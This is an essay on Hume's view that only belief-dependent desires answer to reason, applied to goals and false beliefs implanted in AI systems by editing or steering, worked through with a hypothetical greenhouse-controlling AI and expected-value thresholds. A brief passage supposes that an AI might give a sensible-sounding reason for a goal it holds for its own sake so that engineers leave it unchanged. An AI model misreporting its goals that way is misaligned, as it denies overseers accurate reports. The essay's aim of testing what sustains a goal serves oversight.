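# Belief-dependent desires and whether an AI could reason its way out of an implanted goal

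## Hume's exception, and what an implanted goal is

A belief-dependent desire is a desire that someone has because of a belief about the facts, and that would change or disappear without the belief. For example, a traveller wants to catch the 9:40 train because she thinks it stops at York. When a guard tells her that it doesn't, she no longer wants to catch it. The best-known treatment of such desires is in David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that reason cannot condemn what people want, except for desires that rest on a mistake.

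Hume's exception matters for artificial intelligence because engineers can now implant a new goal in a trained AI system, and they can also change what the system treats as true. If an implanted goal rests on a false belief, an AI that is good at finding out what is true might reason its way out of the goal. Whether that could happen, and whether it would count as reasoning its way out, depends first on how much Hume's exception allows.

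### Why a passion cannot be contrary to reason

Hume's "passions" cover what people today would call emotions, feelings and desires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. Those that lead to action include desire, aversion, hope, fear, grief and joy, along with instincts such as hunger. Hume used "reason" narrowly, to mean the discovery of truth and falsehood, either by comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, or by learning from experience what causes what.

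Hume argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer only because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt, and knowing that one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who cares about neither. Reason only directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else. Hume concluded that reason cannot hold a passion back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. When reason seems to struggle against a passion, he thought, the opposition comes from a second passion so calm that people mistake it for reason.

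The argument that matters most here concerns truth. Hume wrote that a passion is an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything. A belief that the door is locked represents the door as locked, and it is false if the door is unlocked. But being angry, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, does not refer to anything beyond itself. Only a copy that fails to match its original can be contrary to truth or reason, so a passion cannot be contrary to reason.

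Many readers object to this, since anger is usually anger at somebody and a longing for a fruit is surely about the fruit. According to the encyclopedia entry, interpreters still disagree about how to read the argument and whether it is sound. G. J. Mattey, in his notes on *Of the influencing motives of the will*, also sees a problem with Hume's account of ideas. He argues that, by Hume's own account, ideas copy impressions, such as sensations, and sensations are original existences just as much as passions are. This makes it hard to see how an idea could copy an object at all.

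A weaker premise supports the same conclusion, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a distinction that philosophers have drawn since Elizabeth Anscombe, between two "directions of fit". A belief is like a declarative sentence, which the world makes true or false, while a desire is like a command, which a change in the world fulfils. The command "Shut the door" is about a door, but it can't be false. Philosophers have not agreed on what the comparison means literally, but even in this loose form it supports most of Hume's argument, because when a desire and the world fail to match, the desire is unfulfilled and nobody has made an error.

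Hume concluded that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger does not offend against reason, and neither does someone who accepts his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort. Such preferences may be monstrous or foolish, but they contain no mistake about what exists or what causes what, so one cannot correct them by reasoning.

### The two senses of "unreasonable"

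However, judgments accompany passions, and judgments can be false. Hume therefore allowed that a passion may be called unreasonable in two senses. The first is when it rests on belief in something that does not exist, as in Mattey's example of the fear of a ghost. The second is when the person acting on it misjudges causes and effects and so chooses means that cannot achieve the end.

He gave an example of each. A man wants a fruit because he believes it tastes excellent, and his longing ceases when someone convinces him that it does not. Another man wills certain actions to get some good he desires. His willing is "only secondary", since it depends on the belief that the actions will produce the good, and he must become indifferent to them once he discovers that they will not.

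The fruit example does not quite fit the wording of the sense it is meant to illustrate, because the fruit exists and only its excellent taste does not. Later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume stated more broadly that a person may be moved by supposing that a pleasure or pain lies in an object which has no tendency to produce it. He used the fruit example again there, with the fruit seen from a distance and wrongly thought delicious, and said that only two errors can enter into reasonings about action, one about the fruit itself and one about how to reach it. Read this way, the exception covers mistakes about the features for which somebody wants a thing as well as mistakes about whether the thing exists.

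Hume claimed that as soon as people perceive the error, their passions yield to reason "without any opposition". This is a strong claim about both speed and completeness, and he supports it only with the two examples. His theory depends on this claim, because if reason could overcome a passion that resisted it, reason would have a force of its own and his earlier arguments would fail. On his account the passion doesn't resist, because correcting the error removes the belief the passion depended on.

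Hume then qualified this exception. Even when a passion rests on a false judgment, he wrote, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment." In the later discussion he said that calling the passion unreasonable was "figurative and improper", and he regarded the errors as innocent mistakes of fact, for which a person deserves pity more than blame. So on his account reasoning can end a passion, but this is not a verdict on the passion itself. It is disputed whether such a correction can still count as criticism of the desire itself.

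### Final, derivative and implanted goals

The second of Hume's two senses relies on the difference between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume showed how to find the difference by asking "why?" until the answers run out. A man exercises because he wants to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. He can give no reason for hating pain, since this is an "ultimate end". He might instead say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure, but that chain also stops, because something has to be desirable on its own account.

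A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A *derivative goal* is one that it pursues only because it believes that doing so serves another goal. A goal can serve another goal and still be final. The encyclopedia's entry on desire describes a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. If he came to believe that he would sleep soundly either way, he would still want the child to do well. An agent may therefore keep a goal after losing a belief that supported it.

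In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) used the same division for artificial agents. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, even one as odd as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and noted that Hume's view of motivation supports this. He also argued that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He restricted this argument to final goals, and expected an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns relevant facts. This is close to Hume's point about means, but such revision would not remove a final goal that does not depend on a factual belief.

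Hume's term "passion" is hard to apply to a machine, because passions are things that people feel and nobody knows whether an AI feels anything. But the most widely held theory of desire, according to the entry on desire, requires no feelings. On its more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. "Goal" has that sense here, and an AI "believes" whatever it relies on as true when it predicts and chooses. The careful version was a response to the problem of tics, since a woman who tends to stutter does not thereby desire to stutter. Similarly, a controller that opens a vent whenever the thermometer passes 20°C, even when the air outside is hotter, has something like a tic. A controller with the goal of keeping the room cool would leave the vent shut on such a day and lower the blinds.

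An *implanted goal* is a goal that somebody puts into a trained AI system from outside, by changing its weights, its activations or its training data. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that the system uses to turn input into output, and the activations are the intermediate results it computes along the way. An engineer can rewrite chosen weights, train the system further on new material, or leave the weights unchanged and add a prepared pattern of numbers to the activations while the system runs. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) calls the first method parameter editing and the last activation editing, also known as activation steering.

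The same methods can implant beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that implanted false facts in a language model. One method, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on varied machine-written documents that treated the false claim as true. However, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that steering can change a model's answer without recreating the internal state that the model naturally uses to reach it. So a system edited by any of these methods may act as though it had a new goal without having one.

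### The greenhouse and the four-step argument

In a hypothetical case, an AI controls the vents, blinds and coolers of a plant nursery. Someone edits it so that it keeps Greenhouse 7 below 20°C. The AI also believes that the orchids there die above 20°C, but warmer days would not harm them.

The goal and the belief may or may not be connected in this description. The AI may be cooling the greenhouse to save the orchids, in which case the temperature target is a derivative goal and the belief about orchids is its *supporting belief*, the factual belief on which the goal rests. Or the edit may have made keeping Greenhouse 7 cool a final goal, and the AI's false belief about orchids is unrelated to it. A gardener watching the coolers run could not tell which is the case.

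Even the first of these possibilities stretches Hume's wording a little. He spoke of means that are insufficient for the end, whereas cooling is sufficient but unnecessary. But his reason for saying that we become indifferent to the failed means still applies, because the AI cools the greenhouse in the mistaken belief that cooling makes the difference between living and dead orchids. If electricity costs anything, an AI that wants only the orchids' survival has a reason to turn the coolers down.

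The hope that an AI could reason its way out of an implanted goal can now be set out as an argument:

1. The implanted goal rests on a factual belief.
2. The AI finds out that the belief is false.
3. The goal then lapses, which is to say that it stops guiding what the AI does.
4. So the AI has rejected the goal by reasoning.

Each step can fail separately. The first fails if the edit installed the temperature target by itself, with the orchid belief sitting beside it and holding nothing up. Selling the orchids would be one way to find out. An AI that cools for their sake lets the empty greenhouse warm up, whereas an AI for which the temperature is a final goal goes on cooling bare shelves. (Serving as a means is not the only way in which a goal can depend on a belief, so the test would not settle every case.)

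Suppose the AI passes it, and the goal does rest on the belief. The AI may still never find out that the belief is wrong. As long as it succeeds in keeping Greenhouse 7 cool, it never gets the most direct evidence, which is how an orchid there fares at 23°C.

Correcting the AI's belief also doesn't guarantee that it will stop running the coolers. It might have a second reason for cooling, such as a belief that warmth brings fungus. Or the edit might have left behind a habit of cooling that began with the belief about orchids but no longer depends on it. Hume's claim that passions yield to reason "without any opposition" was about people and their appetites. It holds for an edited network only if the part that drives the cooling responds to what the network has learned about orchids, which would have to be tested by experiment.

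Unlike the other steps, step 4 is not a prediction about the greenhouse. Even if the coolers were off and the orchids were thriving at 23°C, it could still be wrong to say that the AI had rejected the goal by reasoning. The retraining that corrected the belief might have accidentally overwritten the goal as well. And even if the AI did reason its way from the corrected belief to dropping the goal, Hume's final view is that the fault lay in the judgment about orchids rather than in the goal.

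## The ways a goal can depend on a belief

Hume describes a man who longs for a fruit but stops when he hears that it tastes bad. His desire may have depended on his belief about the taste in several ways. He may have wanted a pleasant taste and seen the fruit as a way to get one, in which case he will look for something else to eat. He may have wanted that particular fruit, provided it was a good one, and now want nothing. Or he may simply have craved the fruit, and his belief about the taste sustained the craving but was not part of what he craved. Hume's example does not distinguish these cases, since the longing stops in all of them.

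The philosopher Richard Chappell distinguished these ways in *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009). He was responding to Peter Railton's view that a desire carries an expectation about its object and weakens when the object disappoints. Chappell described four structures that link a desire to such an expectation. The belief may concern a means to what the person wants, a condition on wanting it, or a part of what the person wants, or it may only cause the wanting. In a fifth structure, the person wants the thing for its own sake and expects nothing further from it. An implanted goal could have any of these five structures.

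A belief can be false long before anyone gives it up. In the greenhouse example, the belief that the orchids die above 20°C is false from the first day. That can be enough to determine whether the AI is achieving its goal, but whether it keeps cooling the greenhouse depends on whether it still holds the belief.

### Means

Chappell's earlier post *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) describes a prisoner who wants a hacksaw because he believes it will get him out. If he escapes, he has all he wants, with or without the hacksaw, but having it would hardly console him if it proved useless and he stayed in prison. Chappell concludes that the prisoner doesn't really desire the hacksaw at all. One can accept that success depends on achieving the end when somebody wants a thing as a means, without going as far as Chappell does.

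Someone who learns that their belief about how to achieve a goal is false will keep the goal and try another means. *Irrational Desires* (Hubin 1991) describes an investor who wants only to make as much money as possible and plans to buy shares in Megamotors, which are about to crash. If she learns about the crash in time, she will invest in something else, but her desire to make money will be just as strong.

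An AI that cools the greenhouse to save the orchids is in the same position. Once it learns that warmth is harmless, it turns the coolers down and attends to watering or pests. Even if it still believed that warmth harms orchids, it would turn the coolers down if someone put the orchids in chilled glass cases, because it accepts any equally good way of saving them.

The effect of the correction then depends on which goal the edit added. If the AI already cared about the orchids and the edit added only the temperature target, the correction removes the implanted goal. But if the edit added the concern for orchids, the correction leaves the implanted goal in place and makes the AI better at pursuing it.

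### Condition

On the standard view in philosophy, a desire is a relation between a person and one proposition. The desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is false. *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw 2020) describes the puzzle that led Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley to reject this view in *Desires* (2008). Tom wants to eat, then loses his appetite. If he eats anyway, so as not to offend his host, the proposition that Tom eats is true, so on the standard view his earlier desire was satisfied. If he goes to bed without eating, it was frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley think both conclusions are plainly wrong.

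The two obvious ways of writing the condition into the proposition both fail to repair the view. Suppose Tom wants it to be true that he is still hungry and eats. Losing his appetite makes that proposition false, so his desire is frustrated again. Suppose instead that he wants it to be true that he eats if he is still hungry. On the usual logical reading of "if", that proposition is true whenever he isn't hungry, so losing his appetite satisfies his desire for food. A single proposition is either true or false, so the desire can only be satisfied or frustrated, but Tom's case seems to need a third outcome in which it is neither.

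McDaniel and Bradley therefore treat desire as a relation between a person and two propositions, an object and a condition:

- If the condition and the object are both true, the desire is satisfied.
- If the condition is true and the object is false, the desire is frustrated.
- If the condition is false, the desire is cancelled, whatever happens to the object.

According to Chappell's summary of their paper, *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), they compare a conditional desire to a conditional bet. If the bet's condition fails, the bet is off and nobody wins or loses. One of Chappell's examples is a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas, which presupposes that Santa exists. The account also covers ordinary unconditional desires by treating some trivial truth as their condition.

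The greenhouse AI might have a goal of this kind. It wants Greenhouse 7 below 20°C, provided that the orchids in it die above that temperature. Even if the orchids were moved into chilled glass cases, the AI would still want the air around the cases cool as long as it believed this, because it does not want cool air as a means of keeping the orchids alive. In fact, the orchids can survive above 20°C, so the goal has never applied. Each cool afternoon was neither a success nor a failure, although the AI took it for a success. When the AI finds this out, the goal gives it nothing to pursue and no reason to look for a substitute.

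The two-proposition account also explains why an AI can't achieve a conditional goal just by making its condition false. An AI that wanted the proposition "the greenhouse is cool if its orchids need the cold" to be true could make it true by throwing the orchids out. An AI with a conditional goal would gain nothing by doing this, just as a gambler doesn't win a conditional bet by getting the race called off.

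Shaw is "no friend" of the standard view but argues that it can handle Tom's case, because "satisfied" has several senses. It can mean that the proposition Tom wanted to be true is true, or that his state of mind has a true content. It can also mean that the desire ended in its normal way, as hunger does when someone eats rather than takes a pill that removes the appetite. When Tom eats to please his host, what he wanted comes true, but his hunger had already gone, so the meal did not end it. So the standard view is right that his desire is satisfied in the sense of truth, and McDaniel and Bradley are right, without contradicting it, that the desire is not satisfied in the sense of normal ending. If Tom loses his appetite and goes to bed without eating, Shaw accepts that his desire was unsatisfied.

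Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, similarly defends the standard view by separating the desire from the person. A man wants to swim when the moon rises, but he loses interest and doesn't swim. His past desire is frustrated because the swim never happened. Calling the desire frustrated seems odd only because he doesn't feel frustrated.

Both replies work well for someone whose desire is gone by the time it is assessed. They help less with the greenhouse, where the AI still has its goal and the failed condition is about the orchids, not the AI's later wishes. A defender of the standard view would have to name the one proposition that the AI wants to be true, and the two obvious candidates fail here just as they did for Tom. Shaw does not claim that every desire must be either satisfied or frustrated, and grants that McDaniel and Bradley's account might be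 justified by its ability to solve other puzzles. Shaw also identifies a problem with the account. Tom's condition is that he still has the desire, but that desire has the same condition attached, so McDaniel and Bradley need further machinery to state it. This problem does not arise when the condition is about orchids.

It is not fully clear what a conditional desire is. Chappell noted that someone stuck with a craving for chocolate may prefer eating some to going without, but have no desire for chocolate, even a conditional one. Bradley replied that a desire is "warmer" than a preference, more like an urge. Whether or not an AI has urges, the practical sign that it has a conditional goal is that it plans for the goal's object when it believes the condition holds and ignores that object otherwise.

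A goal can also be outweighed without being cancelled. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that an ordinary desire, such as wanting Bob to be happy, is conditional on Bob's happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell objected that he would still want Bob to be happy but would want to avoid the deaths more, and Bradley agreed that this was the better description. Similarly, an AI that shuts off the coolers during a power shortage may still want the greenhouse cool throughout, and will restart them when the power returns.

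### Content

People can easily mistake part of what someone wants for a condition on wanting it. A member of Chappell's class gave the example of wanting tea on condition that there is sugar. Chappell thought this was more plausibly a desire for tea and sugar, because a person who finds the sugar bowl empty has missed out on something. His test is whether the lack is bad from the point of view of the person with the desire. The person's behavior can also help distinguish the two cases. Someone who wants tea with sugar may go out and buy sugar, whereas someone who wants an ice cream later if she still feels like it won't try to work up an appetite.

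In the content version, the AI wants Greenhouse 7 both to be cool and to contain orchids that need the cold. Because the orchids are hardy, the AI has never achieved this goal, and it can't do so by adjusting the coolers.

Correcting the belief might therefore not stop the cooling. The AI could give up, or it could sell the orchids and order a species that really does die above 20°C. If its goal were conditional, the same discovery would give it no reason to replace the orchids, and if its goal were to keep these orchids alive, selling them would make no sense.

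### Mere cause

Hubin describes a woman who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. She once wanted to for the same reason most people do, which is that they are thirsty and believe water will come out. If a neighbour said the water was off, a thirsty person would leave the tap alone, but this woman could still turn it and get exactly what she wanted.

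Hubin distinguishes basic from derivative desires, which correspond to final and derivative goals. He uses the case to show that whether a desire is derivative depends on its present relation to the person's other desires and beliefs, not on its history. A goal that began as a means can therefore become final.

Chappell gives a similar example of an aversion. Someone who likes ice cream gets a headache every time she eats it. She comes to dislike ice cream so thoroughly that she still avoids it after learning how to prevent the headaches. The headaches caused her aversion, but from her point of view they are not part of what she dislikes.

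An objectionable cause does not change what would satisfy a desire either. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, imagines late-night television advertising persuading a sleepless viewer to want a vacuum-powered haircutting device. Heathwood argues that if the viewer gets the device and stays pleased with it, he is better off for getting it, whatever one thinks of the advertising. Heathwood is writing about human welfare, but the point about satisfaction also applies to an AI, which can fully achieve a goal even though an engineer's edit may be an improper way to give it that goal.

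A belief can cause a goal in two ways, which differ in what happens when the belief is corrected. The belief may produce the goal but no longer be needed to sustain it, as with the woman and the taps. For example, the AI may have started cooling the greenhouse for the orchids and, after long training, come to want the temperature for its own sake. Correcting its belief about the orchids would then leave the goal in place. Alternatively, the belief may keep the goal going. Chappell suggests that this could happen through a brute psychological mechanism, or through a second desire to have only desires that live up to their expectations. In this case, the AI would lose its interest in the temperature when it lost its belief about the orchids. Until then, it would succeed whenever the greenhouse was cool, because the orchids were never part of the goal.

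A goal currently depends on a belief only if the belief keeps it going, not if the belief merely produced it in the past.

### The vengeful man

The phrase "based on a false belief" can describe a condition, a part of the content or a cause. Chappell thinks Derek Parfit's work contains a misdescription because it does not separate these. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit discussed aims that people have for their own sake but that rest on false beliefs. His example was wanting to hurt someone because of a false belief that they deserve to suffer, or in revenge for an injury they never caused.

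Chappell replied that the ordinary desire for revenge is conditional. Suppose a man wants Joe to suffer for injuring him. If asked whether he wants Joe to suffer even if somebody else did it, he will presumably say no. His desire presupposes that Joe is guilty, so Joe's innocence cancels it, and hurting Joe would not give him what he wants.

Another man might come to want Joe's suffering because he believed Joe was guilty of the injury, but then go on wanting it whether or not Joe is innocent. He is the only one for whom the false belief is merely a cause of the desire, and he gets what he wants if an innocent Joe suffers. Chappell finds such a person strange and barely comprehensible, like someone whose aim in life is to count blades of grass.

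Parfit had mentioned in a footnote that one could describe his cases as conditional desires. So the disagreement is over whether that description is one acceptable option or, as Chappell holds, the accurate one. (The underlying dispute about which desires give people reasons to act is a separate matter.) Chappell seems right about an avenger who answers as he expects. But his evidence is that imagined answer, and some people who discover they blamed the wrong man go on hating him. Their wish to see him suffer may have had more than one structure. Chappell's scheme allows this, since a desire can be conditional on one thing and causally dependent on another.

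The strange avenger is also a better model of edited machines than of people. People usually resent someone for a supposed offence, and their resentment stays tied to it. An engineer can give an AI a temperature target without making that target conditional on anything.

### Five goals and one pattern of cooling

In the purely final version, the belief about the orchids neither caused the temperature goal nor sustains it. The table compares this case with the other four. Its last column is based on the assumption that the AI acts consistently on its goal and has no other reason for cooling.

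| Version | What the AI wants | What the falsity of the belief does | What the AI does after giving up the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | The orchids alive | Leaves the goal standing, though cooling is no longer needed for it | Stops paying for the cooling and looks after the orchids in other ways |
| Condition | Greenhouse 7 below 20°C, provided its orchids die above that | Cancels the goal | Stops cooling and seeks no substitute |
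| Content | Greenhouse 7 below 20°C with orchids in it that need the cold | Frustrates the goal | Gives up, or brings in orchids that do need the cold |
| Mere cause | Greenhouse 7 below 20°C | Makes no difference to what satisfies the goal | Stops if the belief kept the goal going, and otherwise carries on |
| Purely final | Greenhouse 7 below 20°C | Makes no difference | Carries on cooling |

Before the correction, the AI runs the coolers on a hot afternoon under all five versions of the goal. In the means version, it does so because it believes the orchids will die otherwise. In the conditional version, it does so because it believes the condition holds. In the content version, it believes that the part of the goal about the plants is already met and that only the temperature needs attention. In the remaining two, it simply wants the greenhouse cool. Nobody could tell from months of temperature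 records and electricity bills which goal the AI has.

Saying that the AI "wants" the greenhouse cool does not distinguish the five versions either. Grano and Phillips-Brown argue in *(Counter)factual want ascriptions and conditional belief* that someone wants a thing if she prefers what she believes would happen with it to what she believes would happen without it. They designed this account for cases like Wu's, who wants a promotion and is sure he won't get one. But on this account "the AI wants Greenhouse 7 below 20°C" is also true in all five versions, because in each the AI prefers what it expects from a cool greenhouse to what it expects from a warm one.

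### Questions that tell the five apart

We could ask the AI, "Would you still want this if the orchids were gone?" The true answer is yes if the goal is purely final, and no if the orchids are the end it serves, a condition for having it, or part of its content.

The question is ambiguous, though, and the ambiguity matters when the belief is a cause. A passenger who says "If I fall asleep, I want you to wake me at York" is expressing a wish she has now about a later situation. If she says "If I skip lunch, I'll want an early dinner", she is predicting a wish she doesn't have yet. An AI whose belief merely sustains its goal wants, now, for the greenhouse to be cool even if the orchids are gone, so it could truthfully answer yes on the first reading. It could also truthfully answer no on the second, because it would stop wanting this once it learned that the orchids were gone.

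Further questions separate the cases in which the answer was no. The first is whether chilled glass cases would do just as well, and only an AI that cools as a means should say yes. The other two are whether it would be a loss if the orchids had never needed the cold, and whether the AI would then look for orchids that did. The AI should say yes to both if the orchids' delicacy is part of what it wants, and no if their delicacy is a condition of the desire.

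The two hardest kinds to tell apart are a conditional goal and a goal sustained by a belief. In both cases, the AI stops cooling when it gives up the belief and doesn't seek a substitute. Chappell distinguishes them by asking afterwards whether the agent got what it wanted. He discussed a man who eats what he believes is the last peach for months, then learns days later that peaches are plentiful. Chappell thought the man had plainly got what he wanted, so the belief was only a cause of his desire. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the man may have wanted the peach as the last one for a while, in which case he got the peach but not what made him want it. They did not reach agreement, even though they were discussing a single peach and knew all the facts.

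On Hubin's account, a purely final goal and a goal that a belief produced but no longer supports are both final. They differ in how the AI came to have them, so no question about what it wants now can tell them apart.

A model's answers to these questions are weak evidence, partly because people's answers are too. Farokhi Kakesh describes Jamie, who says he wants a Persian rug but protests when his mother gives him one made to hang on a wall, because he wanted it for the living room floor and hadn't said so. If he would be content with any Persian rug, he was wrong about how specific his wish was. Farokhi Kakesh argues that people can make this mistake because their desires are not transparent to them. There may not even be a fact to report. According to *Theorizing about Desire*, the philosopher Liz Harman suggests that a child who wants to be a fireman has an unconditional desire that he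 hasn't thought through, because he takes it for granted that he will still want this as an adult. An edit could likewise leave an AI disposed to cool the greenhouse without settling what it should do if the orchids turned out to be hardy.

An AI's answers and its control of the coolers may also depend on different parts of the network. Language models learn from human writing, in which people cool greenhouses to protect plants, so the AI is likely to answer "for the orchids" whatever drives the cooling. The finding of Shih and colleagues about steered answers suggests that editing can widen the gap between what the AI says and what drives the cooling. And if Bostrom is right that an agent has reason to protect its final goals, an AI that wants the temperature for its own sake might mention the orchids because engineers are more likely to leave a sensible-looking goal alone.

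It is better to turn the questions into tests. The nursery can sell the orchids, install the glass cases or offer the AI a more delicate species, then watch what it does with the coolers. A single result can mislead, though. Farokhi Kakesh recounts a case from Grant and Phillips-Brown's *Getting what you want* (2019), in which Millie wants to drink milk but won't drink the only milk in the house because it has gone off. Similarly, an AI that leaves a faulty cooler switched off may still want the greenhouse cool, so the nursery would have to vary one thing at a time.

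The nursery can test even the hardest pair to tell apart, if it does so while the AI still thinks the orchids are probably delicate. It can ask the AI to program a simple controller that will run Greenhouse 7 for a year without the AI. After a month, the controller will receive the result of a trial on the orchids. If the goal is conditional, the AI should program the controller to stop cooling if the orchids prove hardy. If the belief only sustains the goal, the AI now wants the greenhouse cool whatever the trial shows, so it should program the controller to ignore the result.

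## Calculating when a corrected belief ends a goal

People rarely give up a belief all at once. If a gardener who thinks her orchids are delicate sees one survive a warm month, she becomes less sure but may keep running the coolers to be safe. The greenhouse AI could do the same. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can be used to calculate how sure the AI would have to be that the orchids aren't delicate before it switched the coolers off.

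### Expected value

An agent finds the *expected value* of an action by scoring how much it wants each possible outcome, multiplying each score by the outcome's probability, and adding up the results. On the standard theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest total. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) give the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. She has a 40% chance of getting in, which is worth 20 to her after accounting for the effort of applying. A wasted application is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. Applying has an expected value of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she should apply.

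In the greenhouse example, suppose the AI values living orchids at 100 and dead ones at 0, and counts cooling as a loss of 10. Suppose also that cooling is sure to save the orchids, and let *p* be the AI's estimate of the probability that they will die without it.

| | Orchids delicate (probability *p*) | Orchids hardy (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Coolers on | 90 | 90 |
| Coolers off | 0 | 100 |

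Running the coolers has an expected value of 90 either way. Leaving them off has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*). Cooling is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0.1, which is the cost of cooling divided by the value of the orchids.

This threshold is a long way below one half. An AI that has come to think the orchids are probably hardy should still cool them if it puts the chance that they are delicate at more than one in ten. (The threshold is the same for a conditional goal, if a cool greenhouse is worth 100 when the condition holds and nothing when it fails.)

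### How much evidence it takes

Suppose the edit leaves the AI with a *p* of 0.9. Cooling is then worth 90, and leaving the coolers off is worth 10.

*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It is easiest to apply to odds. A *p* of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the orchids are delicate. If the AI sees evidence that would be ten times as likely if the orchids were hardy as if they were delicate, it divides those odds by ten.

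Suppose the nursery keeps one plant at 23°C for a month. A hardy orchid would certainly survive, and a delicate one would have a one in ten chance. If the plant survives, the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:10, and *p* falls to about 0.47. The AI now thinks the orchids are more likely hardy than not, but it keeps cooling because leaving the coolers off is worth only about 53, compared with 90 for cooling. If a second plant also survives, the odds fall to 9:100 and *p* to about 0.083. Leaving the coolers off is then worth about 92, which is more than cooling, so the goal lapses.

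The AI's odds against "they survive" have to fall from 9 to 1 to less than 1 to 9, so the evidence must favour "they survive" by more than 81 to 1. Two surviving plants favour it by 100 to 1 if they are independent evidence. If both were cuttings from one unusually tough parent, the second would add little to the first.

The figure of 81 depends on how firmly the edit fixed the belief. With an implanted *p* of 0.99, the evidence would have to exceed 891 to 1, which takes three surviving plants. With a *p* of exactly 1, no amount of evidence would be enough, because the odds in favour of "hardy" start at zero and multiplying them leaves them at zero. An engineer's edit could impose such certainty, though careful agents avoid it. Strohmaier and Messerli, for example, describe someone who has just learned that the winning lottery number is the one on her ticket, and they put her confidence at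 99.999% because she might have misread it.

The evidence needed also depends on the cost of cooling. If cooling cost 50, evidence of more than 9 to 1 would end the goal, so a single surviving plant would be enough. If it cost 1, the AI would need evidence of more than 891 to 1. An AI can therefore keep pursuing a low-cost goal even when it thinks the belief behind it is very unlikely to be true.

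### Change through belief and change through taste

Only *p* has changed. The AI wants living orchids and dislikes the cost of electricity exactly as much after the trial as before it. Strohmaier and Messerli's lottery example has the same form. Someone is indifferent between two tickets until she learns that the left-hand one has won, and then she strongly prefers it. She wanted a winning ticket all along. They call her preference for winning *fundamental* and her preference for the left-hand ticket *derived*, a distinction that matches the one between final and derivative goals.

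*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Richard Bradley, 2009) describes three models of how preferences change. In the first, only the agent's information changes. In the second, her prior beliefs can change as well. In the third, her fundamental desires can change too, as when her tastes change. An edit that raises *p* to 0.9 without any evidence about orchids changes the AI's prior belief, and the surviving plants then provide information. The third model is needed only if the value the AI places on the orchids, or on anything else it wants for its own sake, also changes.

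Bradley made the contrast precise by considering how the agent ranks complete possible worlds, in which every detail is settled. As Strohmaier and Messerli present his condition, the agent's fundamental preferences stay the same if it ranks every pair of these worlds in the same order before and after the change. The greenhouse calculation needs slightly more than a stable ranking, because if the value of living orchids dropped from 100 to 50, the AI would rank the outcomes in the same order but the threshold for cooling would rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

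Bradley's earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), makes belief-driven preference change depend on a condition about conditional preferences, which are what an agent prefers on the supposition that something is true. In the greenhouse example, these preferences don't change. Even when *p* was 0.9, the AI preferred to have the coolers off on the supposition that the orchids were hardy, by 100 to 90. The trial made that supposition likely, so a preference the AI already had began to determine what it did.

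Other changes do not work through belief. *A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) describes an agent who cares about only some of the features of each option. Her preferences can change because different features come to matter to her, even if she learns nothing. An edit could change the greenhouse AI in this way. The AI already knew what temperature each cooler setting would produce, and the edit would make it care about the temperature.

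New information can also change a fundamental preference by accident. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all desire for company after a letter brings news of a death. The news causes the change but gives the person no reason to think worse of parties. Similarly, if retraining the AI on facts about orchids happened to cut the value it places on them from 100 to 5, the AI would switch off the coolers even if it still believed the orchids were delicate.

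The calculation shows what an AI would do if it combined its beliefs and values consistently. How far a real system does this is an open question. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, criticises Bradley's model as unrealistic and says it neglects an important mechanism of change. He was writing about preferences in general, and there is even less reason to expect an edited network to follow Bayesian rules consistently.

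### Goals that are partly final

So far the AI has wanted a cool greenhouse only for the sake of the orchids. Suppose the edit also gave cooling some value of its own, *k*. Running the coolers is now worth 90 + *k*, and leaving them off is still worth 100(1 − *p*). Running them is worth more if 100*p* + *k* is greater than 10. If *p* again starts at 0.9, the evidence needed to end the cooling grows quickly as *k* approaches 10.

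| Value of cooling as such (*k*) | The AI cools if *p* is above | Evidence needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | More than 81 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | More than 171 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.01 | More than 891 to 1 |
| Above 10 | Any value, including 0 | None is enough |

With a *k* of 12, the AI cools even if it is certain that the orchids are hardy. Yet the goal looks almost entirely derivative at the start, because the belief about the orchids contributes 90 of the 102 units in favour of cooling when *p* is 0.9. If an engineer asked the AI which consideration weighed most, it would truthfully name the orchids, and the engineer might expect the correction to work. Whether it works depends on whether the final part of the goal alone outweighs the units against cooling, and here 12 exceeds 10.

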